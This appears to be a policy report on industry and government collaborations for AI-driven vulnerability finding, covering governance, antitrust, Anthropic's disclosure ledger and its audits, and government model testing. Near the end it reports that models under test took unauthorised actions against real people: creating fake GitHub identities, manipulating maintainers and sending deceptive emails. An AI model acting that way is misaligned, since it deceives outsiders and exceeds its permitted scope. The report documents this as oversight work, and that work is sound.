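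Other governments have contributed in narrower ways. Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are among the donors to the Common Good Cyber Fund, which the Internet Society runs for non-profit security organisations. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws. Woeste (2026) reports that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges audits, is still verifying the competition's findings and reporting them to maintainers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that governments also fund the search for flaws in open-source software, but evidence from maintainers suggests that money for repairs would be more useful.

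Public money has its own risks. Germany's agency depends on the federal budget, which parliament can cut, though only openly. Governments can also attach political conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million security grant from the US National Science Foundation because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. Three months later Anthropic gave it the same amount. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, called the gift outstanding news, especially after that withdrawal.

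## How the collaborations are governed

The companies that supply the models and most of the money also make most of the decisions. How much say anyone else has depends on the collaboration's legal form. Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber are programmes, each run by one company through contracts with its users. The Linux Foundation hosts Akrites as a project with paying members. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association where AI companies share information about dangers in their own models.

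### Who decides in each form

| | One company's programme | Foundation project | Industry association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber | Akrites | Frontier Model Forum |
| Who admits members | Anthropic or OpenAI | The governing board, at least for open-source projects | The Forum, under criteria its founders set |
| Who can expel them | The same company | Not public | Not public |
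| Who changes the rules | The same company | Probably the board, with the Linux Foundation's approval | Probably the member companies |
| What members owe | Security measures, and payment once any free credits run out | One to ten engineers, a fee and secrecy | Financial support; sharing is voluntary |
| Outsiders' role | No seat | Open-source projects may join, without a role in governance | No part in the information exchange |

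Anthropic sets the rules of its programme, and in October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. OpenAI had reorganised its own programme in August. Members of either programme can leave if they dislike a change, but they then lose access to the model. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier, which gives it some influence over admission, but it has no vote on the programme's rules.

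A company acting alone can move quickly. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced Glasswing. By contrast, Akrites planned to open its platform about three months after its launch, and the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its founding to reach a signed agreement on sharing information.

Akrites does not appear to have published its charter. The Linux Foundation invited organisations that contribute engineers or money to take part, but its launch statement did not describe a board. As a guide, *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, which covers another Linux Foundation project, lets the governing board amend the charter with the foundation's approval. Linux Foundation projects commonly give each top-tier member a board seat. If Akrites does the same, Premier members such as Ericsson will have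 much more say than the maintainers whose code they repair.

Akrites plans to release its finished platform as open source, according to Poireault, so dissatisfied outsiders could run their own copy, an option Glasswing doesn't offer. They would still have to find their own engineers and persuade people to send them reports.

### What Frontier Model Forum members exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. They limited membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with those six members.

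All the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- Threats to the models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to them or manipulate them. Members may share who is behind an attempt and the technical traces it leaves.
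- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The exchange does not replace the reporting of ordinary software flaws. If a model finds a bug in the Linux kernel, the report should go to the kernel's maintainers or Akrites. If someone discovers that a new model can combine several such bugs into an attack, that finding could go to the Forum's members as a capability of concern.

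Sharing is voluntary, restricted to members, and supposed to cover only major risks to national security and public safety. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It also practised with already public material, alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse.

A company's incentive to share information depends on the kind of information. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a warning helps rivals without giving away much. Reporting a dangerous capability, however, may reveal how advanced an unreleased model is. Companies therefore have more reason to keep quiet about the discoveries that rivals and governments would most want to hear about early. The full agreement is not public, as one forum commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists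 in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026), published in February, reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes in biology or cybersecurity. The update did not cover how often members shared, who contributed or which safeguards changed as a result. The Forum also announced plans for a pilot with AI companies that are not members.

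In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to the web article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. The copying is done by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can count as unauthorised use of a model, which falls under the agreement's second category. Stopping it also protects the three companies' sales from cheaper competitors.

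The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share. It described briefings to government as voluntary for developers, on terms that both sides find useful. The Forum does not appear to have published a later account of the exchange or said whether the pilot with non-members began. Its record up to December therefore shows that competitors can exchange sensitive safety information, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much this has improved safety.

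### The independent body that Anthropic suggested

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it wrote that "an independent, third-party body" with private and public members might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Eight months later, nobody appears to have created such a body, and Anthropic has folded Glasswing into a larger programme that it also runs.

Two other initiatives have taken on parts of the job. Akrites coordinates repairs, but nearly all of its founders are companies, and it has promised governments only that it will coordinate with them. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse. Poireault reported that it would involve several federal agencies and private partners. That is closer to the mix Anthropic described, but the government leads the clearinghouse.

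OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the work and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

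*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of that work. The group was considering well-known people for the leadership, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

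The companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports that a draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Some people in the industry fear that the new authority will raise barriers for competitors, especially developers of open models.

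The founders based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, but they have copied only part of it. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The reported plan has no such government supervisor, and Stan writes that the new authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. The authority would set standards for AI models, but it would not decide which defenders get restricted models or who repairs the flaws those defenders find. Even if it opens on time, another organization will have to take on Glasswing's work.

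### Sellers, rivals and investors

Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos models and charges them once any free credits run out. It also sells the code-scanning product Claude Security. When it decides whether to admit an organisation to its programme, it is therefore making a decision about both public safety and a possible customer. OpenAI is in the same position with its cyber models.

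Many of Glasswing's partners also have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Four of the 11 launch partners have invested in the company or agreed to do so. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars since 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Google and Microsoft build competing models as well, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. The Linux Foundation, another Glasswing partner, hosts Akrites and received a $2.5 million donation from Anthropic for two of the foundation's security bodies.

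Partners that have a stake in Anthropic, or that need its permission to keep using the model, are poorly placed to criticise how it runs the programme. These ties do not show that Anthropic chose its partners for profit. The power and water companies it added in June fit its stated aim of protecting software that many people depend on.

Akrites has different conflicts of interest, because some of its founders sell repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that customers of Lightwell's top service must already have vulnerability reports and access to a model such as Mythos or GPT Cyber. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore help determine who can buy that service when they decide whom to admit to their own programmes.

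Akrites also prioritises reports using lists that its members define. Its technology chief, Christopher Robinson, said that reports from Lightwell or Chainguard's Athena, for example, will take priority. A bank that pays IBM may therefore get attention before a university researcher with an equally serious finding. This may be justified because Lightwell and Athena can check a flaw before passing it on, but Akrites could give the same priority to any report with a working demonstration and a tested fix. Robinson also requires people who want Akrites' help to submit a patch. That saves its engineers work, but pushes organisations that can't fix the flaws they find towards the paid services.

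### Does the developer know best?

Developers can defend their control over access by pointing out that they test the model before anyone else, see how people try to misuse it, and can adjust its safety classifiers. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. An outside committee would have needed Anthropic's own data to make a sound decision about general release. A mistake would also have been hard to undo, because exploits attackers had already built would keep working after Anthropic withdrew the model.

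This is a good argument for letting the developer hold a model back, but a much weaker one for letting it choose which defenders get access first. Anthropic has no special knowledge of which country's water supply or which hospital network is most exposed, and the bodies that supervise those services may know more. The developer also doesn't need to be the only judge of the model, since the UK's AI Security Institute learned a great deal about Mythos Preview by testing it. Anthropic could still decide when a model is ready for restricted access and let a board with outside members decide the order in which defenders are admitted.

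### How the law treats sharing among rivals

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that chooses its own customers usually makes no agreement with its rivals, so Glasswing's basic design carries less antitrust risk than Akrites or the Forum. The risk returns when Glasswing's members exchange information, because several of them compete with each other.

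In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Threat information is usually technical, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and rivals learn little from it about prices, output or business plans. The agencies said they would weigh the effects of each exchange instead of treating it as automatically illegal. But the statement does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which left companies with less guidance on joint work that goes beyond cyber threats.

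The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection by allowing companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. The indicators include software vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act explicitly does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

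Flaw reports sent to Akrites fit this law well, as do most reports of attacks on AI companies' systems and probably some reports of jailbreaks. A Forum member's discovery that its model can help design a pathogen probably does not fit, because the danger is not to a computer system.

Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November as part of a temporary spending law. Early in 2026, lawmakers extended it to 30 September 2026. Protection for anything companies shared after that date depends on another renewal, but information they shared while the Act was in force stays protected.

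Lawmakers have also proposed antitrust protection specifically for AI companies. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill for a narrow exemption covering threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). By September, senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

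### What remains risky to coordinate

Sharing a flaw and its fix is fairly safe under antitrust law, but agreeing on prices or customers is not. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on what to charge for their cyber models, the security purpose would not protect them. An agreement to refuse the same applicants could count as a boycott, even if both companies believed those applicants were dangerous. They can more safely exchange evidence that someone has misused a model and then decide separately whether to cut off access.

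Agreeing on when to release models is riskier still, because a joint delay limits what customers can buy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The headline indicates that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. A joint delay might give defenders more time than any one company could by waiting alone, since a rival could release a similar model the next week. But it would also protect the leading companies from competition with each other, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security or limiting competition was the main motive.

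Akrites could face a related problem if it expels a member. If Chainguard broke an Akrites embargo, as it broke the one on the PHP flaws, Red Hat might have a say in removing it, even though Red Hat's Lightwell competes with Chainguard's Athena. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buyers' cooperative was not automatically illegal, but it left open a stricter approach for groups with market power or exclusive access to a resource that rivals need to compete. Early knowledge of unfixed flaws could become such a resource if most finders report through Akrites. Akrites would reduce the legal risk and help members trust the result if it published its grounds for expulsion and left the decision to people who do not compete with the accused member.

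## What the public is told, and how outsiders check it

Companies in a voluntary arrangement choose what to publish about it. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each open-source flaw it has reported or plans to report. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited the ledger since April. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* calls Anthropic the first organisation to do this work publicly enough for others to examine. The ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's members find in their own products, so outsiders cannot see most of the programme.

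### How a hash commits its author to a finding

Anthropic wants to prove later what it had found, without telling attackers where the flaw is. It uses a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code that a program calculates from a document. The same document always produces the same code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its code or write a second document with the same code.

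Anthropic published hashes for some unpatched flaws in April and has listed them on the ledger since May. Anthropic describes the procedure in its guide to the dashboard:

1. Anthropic writes the details of a finding into a text file, including the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It calculates the file's hash with a standard method, SHA-3-512, and publishes only the hash.
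3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one on the ledger.

If the file's hash matches the published one, Anthropic has not altered the file since it published the hash. It cannot have raised the severity afterwards or added details that somebody else published in the meantime. A match does not prove that the flaw is real, because a false claim can be hashed too. The ledger also omits some findings, including those that the outside security firms reject, so nobody else can recalculate Anthropic's true-positive rate.

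The dates are weaker evidence than the contents. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by 8 September. The ledger therefore cannot show outsiders that a hash dated early July existed before the late August update.

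After Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger also shows its status, severity ratings and discovery date. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, but if it withdraws a finding before that point, readers see only the hash and the commitment date. A harmless correction also withdraws the old hash and creates a new one, so readers cannot tell it from a false alarm.

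### Entries that stayed closed

Hashes become useful evidence only when Anthropic publishes the files they were computed from. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline and still undisclosed, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports past the deadline, without saying how many. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would publish the reports from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the 30-day one Anthropic was about to adopt.

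Some of the delays may be justified. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and longer ones in extenuating circumstances. But the ledger does not show which entries have an extension, so readers cannot distinguish a deliberate extension from a missed deadline. Project Zero's fixed deadlines are easier to check, because they apply whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. According to Silvanovich, the deadlines are fixed because negotiating over individual bugs was becoming unmanageable.

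Anthropic's new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without a check by the outside firms. If many future reports take that route, a large share of findings may have no fixed date for public disclosure.

### The report promised within 90 days

On 7 April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, or by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose. Its progress report of 22 May covered each of these subjects, at least in outline, so on a literal reading Anthropic kept its promise.

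It is less clear that this was the report people had been led to expect. Anthropic titled it "An initial update" and said it would provide "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches. In June, flyingpenguin (2026), a critical briefing for company boards, still advised readers to wait for the Glasswing report and reassess after 6 July. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller report. Its Glasswing page has entries only for April and October, and Anthropic's *Security*, a list of its announcements, includes no such report between the end of July and early December. Newer figures have come from the dashboard and announcements such as the launch of OSS Scanner.

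The May report gave the least detail about the partners' work. It said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, though another sentence credited that total to Anthropic and the partners together. It did not say how many of the flaws had been confirmed or fixed. As examples, it said that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release and that a bank had stopped a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer with the model's help. Readers can check the first example in the company's release notes, but they must rely on Anthropic for the second because it did not name the bank.

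### Confidentiality agreements

Members could say little at first because their agreements with Anthropic required them to keep findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the members had asked for these terms because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their participation became known.

Under Anthropic's original terms, a member that found a flaw in widely used software might have been unable to warn a company outside the collaboration that depended on it. On 18 May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic had begun loosening the terms the week before, so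 the letter cannot have started the change, though other critics had been pressing for it.

Under the revised terms, members may disclose their participation and, at their own discretion, share findings, tools, code and working methods. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients as other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Members must still allow time for patches and hold back details that would help an attacker.

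The new terms removed an obstacle to warning people but did much less for public accountability, because they allow members to speak without requiring them to. A company that left many flaws open can stay silent while others announce how many they fixed. Members' statements are therefore likely to give too favourable a picture, even if each is accurate. Mozilla's account of its Firefox repairs is stronger evidence than most, because outsiders can inspect the browser's code and security notices.

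### VulnCheck's audit

One of the two ways Garrity checks Anthropic's record is to count the CVEs that credit the company. This count is more independent than Anthropic's own totals because someone else, often the software's maker, usually has to accept that a flaw deserves an entry. Searching for the company's name alone would overstate the number. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 credited its researchers and only one mentioned Glasswing.

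Garrity now combines CVE records with GitHub's security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger, and reads advisories by hand to find credits the search missed. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 and nearly twice the 230 listed on Anthropic's dashboard.

Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let someone without an account read the site's database. VulnCheck considers two a small number for a model that Anthropic presented as so dangerous. But the number could be low either because the flaws were harmless or because users patched them before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the programme.

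Garrity also compares successive versions of the dashboard and ledger. The table gives VulnCheck's figures, except for the last row, which comes from Anthropic's dashboard on the same dates.

| | 8 September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Listed on the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked "fixed" on the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
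| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |
| True-positive rate | 91.4% | 94.2% | +2.8 points |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 | +208 |

VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and fixed only 15 more. The last row contradicts the claim about fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German website's reply to the audit, points out that Anthropic knew of 629 patches and that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" on the ledger.

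Anthropic's records don't fully explain the gap between 629 and 217. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details, which could explain some of the gap if the ledger keeps a patched flaw under "disclosed" until then. But all 421 patches that Anthropic knew of by 8 September were more than 45 days old by 2 November, so the ledger is probably out of date unless Anthropic extended the wait for many of them. Garrity reported in September that Anthropic's three public lists gave different counts of CVEs and advisories. VulnCheck is therefore right that the public record is unreliable, even though 15 greatly understates the number of new patches.

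### Which total to divide by

The fix rate depends heavily on what one counts as a finding:

- The 217 "fixed" entries are 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates.
- They are 3.0% of the 7,349 entries on the ledger.
- They are 4.1% of the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings.
- Anthropic's 629 patches are 12.4% of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers.

The first percentage shows that very little of the model's output has led to a published fix. It is a poor measure of repair, because most candidates are unchecked guesses and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. The last percentage is the fairest to maintainers, but it still counts reports they had only just received. Anthropic added 4,613 of the 7,349 entries to the ledger after 8 September. It may have reported some of those flaws earlier, since it updates the ledger in batches, but many of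 the reports were probably less than 90 days old.

These totals are easy to mix up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

A better measure would follow the flaws reported in a given month and count how many had patches 90 days later. Outsiders can only roughly estimate this, because the ledger does not show when Anthropic sent a report until Anthropic reveals the finding. The estimate still looks bad, since about 60% of the flaws reported by 22 May had no known patch more than five months later.

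### Duplicates and severity

VulnCheck gives two figures for duplicates, 1,654 in its text and 1,670 in its table. The figure in the table is probably wrong, because the status counts that Poireault reports add up to 7,349 only if there are 1,654 duplicates.

The increase in duplicates shows that Anthropic had reported many flaws more than once, since its guide defines a duplicate on the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. These repeats made its earlier totals too high and presumably gave maintainers extra work. When Anthropic stopped counting them in November, three of its published totals fell. VulnCheck instead takes the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity has better evidence of rediscovery in the September audit, which found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic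 reported them.

VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% true-positive rate because of the number of duplicates and withdrawals. KIberblick replies that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and that Anthropic openly counts duplicates as valid. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the rate does not measure the accuracy of the other 83%.

The sources differ more sharply on severity. Among the findings whose ratings Garrity could compare in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard shows much closer agreement between Claude and the outside firms, with identical ratings for 88% of 1,868 findings. How findings were selected probably explains part of this. The dashboard comparison includes only reviewed findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting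 serious ones, so a finding that a firm downgraded is less likely to appear. In May, Anthropic reported on all the findings it had assessed from those the model rated high or critical, and the firms kept only 69% of the confirmed ones in those two grades. The corresponding figure in the November comparison is 96%.

Commercial interests may affect how each side presents these figures. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick notes that the audit ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. KIberblick runs its own AI scanning service, which it compares favourably with Anthropic's. These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, and readers can check most of it against the dashboard. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

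### Repairs nobody outside can see

KIberblick's most important objection is that the audit omits flaws members fix in their own software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw with Mythos Preview and quietly repairs it, the ledger doesn't include the repair, and any CVE may not mention Anthropic. Members reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks, so these private repairs could greatly outnumber the 629 known open-source patches.

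General vulnerability statistics offer some indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVEs rose to more than 3.5 times the record set before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The few hundred CVEs credited to Anthropic account for little of that rise. The rest may include members' uncredited findings, but it may also include flaws that other people found with other models. Complete data could therefore show that Glasswing has achieved much more than the ledger suggests, but its supporters cannot cite unreported repairs as evidence.

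### Schneier's objection

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, posted on 8 June, Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy" in figures that showed so many flaws and so few patches. His main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect told the public "trust us". A commenter replied that, without the missing data, Schneier also could not support his claim that Mythos was no better than other models.

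Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing members' findings before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk. This is a strong reason not to disclose where an unfixed flaw is or how to exploit it. It doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't said how many of their 10,000 flaws the members have fixed, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from that number.

### What Anthropic could publish safely

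Project Zero already publishes more about unfixed flaws than Anthropic does. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team, within about a week of reporting a flaw, names the software maker and product and gives the report date and deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) showed, for example, that the team had reported flaws in macOS to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January. The team leaves out technical details and exploit code, according to The Record. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) still had "mixed feelings" about these early notices.

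Naming the product carries little risk for macOS, which attackers search constantly anyway. It is riskier for a small library with one volunteer maintainer. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and an attacker who knew which ones contained serious unfixed flaws could skip the rest. Anthropic could therefore name the products of large companies and keep small projects anonymous until they have a patch. It could also publish the following without pointing to any flaw:

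- the date of each report, and whether the maintainer has an extension and why;
- for each month's reports, how many flaws maintainers had accepted, rejected and patched after 30, 60 and 90 days;
- the number of findings that the outside firms rejected, by the model's severity rating;
- combined totals for members' own software, showing how many flaws they had found, confirmed, fixed and left open.

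Anthropic could make the hash dates more convincing by sending each day's hashes to an independent timestamping service.

The public would have to trust the members' totals unless someone checked them. An auditor bound to keep the flaws secret could draw a random sample of the 10,000 and check how many the members had fixed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share fixed to within about five percentage points. A government body could do the audit, but the US government has not published its own voluntary framework for frontier models, so the auditor would also need to publish its methods and results.

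## Government testing and the voluntary federal framework

Government testers can examine a model before the public sees it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done most of this work. CAISI tests models that developers agree to hand over. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, led by security agencies under rules that the White House has not published.

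### How CAISI gets models to test

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

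Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so a tester with only the public version of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would have learned almost nothing about its hacking ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

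If CAISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to make changes. CAISI cannot order a fix, delay a release, fine a company or demand access to a model. Other officials have stronger powers. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which it used against two Anthropic models on 12 June.

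CAISI has also lost much of its ability to warn the public. According to a source in Axios's *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement soon after it appeared. In June they told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results within the government.

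### What the UK institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release, but it publishes many of its findings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July finding that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake GitHub identities, tried to manipulate real maintainers and sent deceptive emails.

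The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safety classifiers. Testing a model without safeguards can therefore harm outsiders, and CAISI often receives models without them. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner.

Its disclosure named both models and was awkward for the institute and the developers, yet gave attackers little they could use. This weakens the case for halting CAISI's public reports completely. But a tester that relies on developers' goodwill has to be careful with publicity, because a developer can withhold its next model after an embarrassing report.

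### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has two main parts. Section 2 concerns defence, and Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a vulnerability clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to work with companies that choose to join to prevent duplicate scanning, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate patches.

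Section 3 concerns the models themselves, and gave the agencies 60 days:

- Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials.
- Section 3(b) requires a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will have early access.
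- Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Under the order, a developer could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, so the government would see it before even the first outside defenders. Press accounts usually describe the access as up to 30 days before public release instead. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 20 May reported that an earlier draft had asked for at least 90 days before public release.

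The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Section 2 does direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such defenders have been hard for company-run programmes to reach, but the order does not reserve places for them.

The order does not mention CAISI, but NIST's director has a consulting role on behalf of the commerce secretary, so CAISI could still contribute indirectly. CAISI also continued its work and was reviewing GPT-5.6 later in June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026).

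### The framework since August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the document with more than ten companies, including those three as well as Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

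People briefed on the meeting described the main terms to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
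- Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

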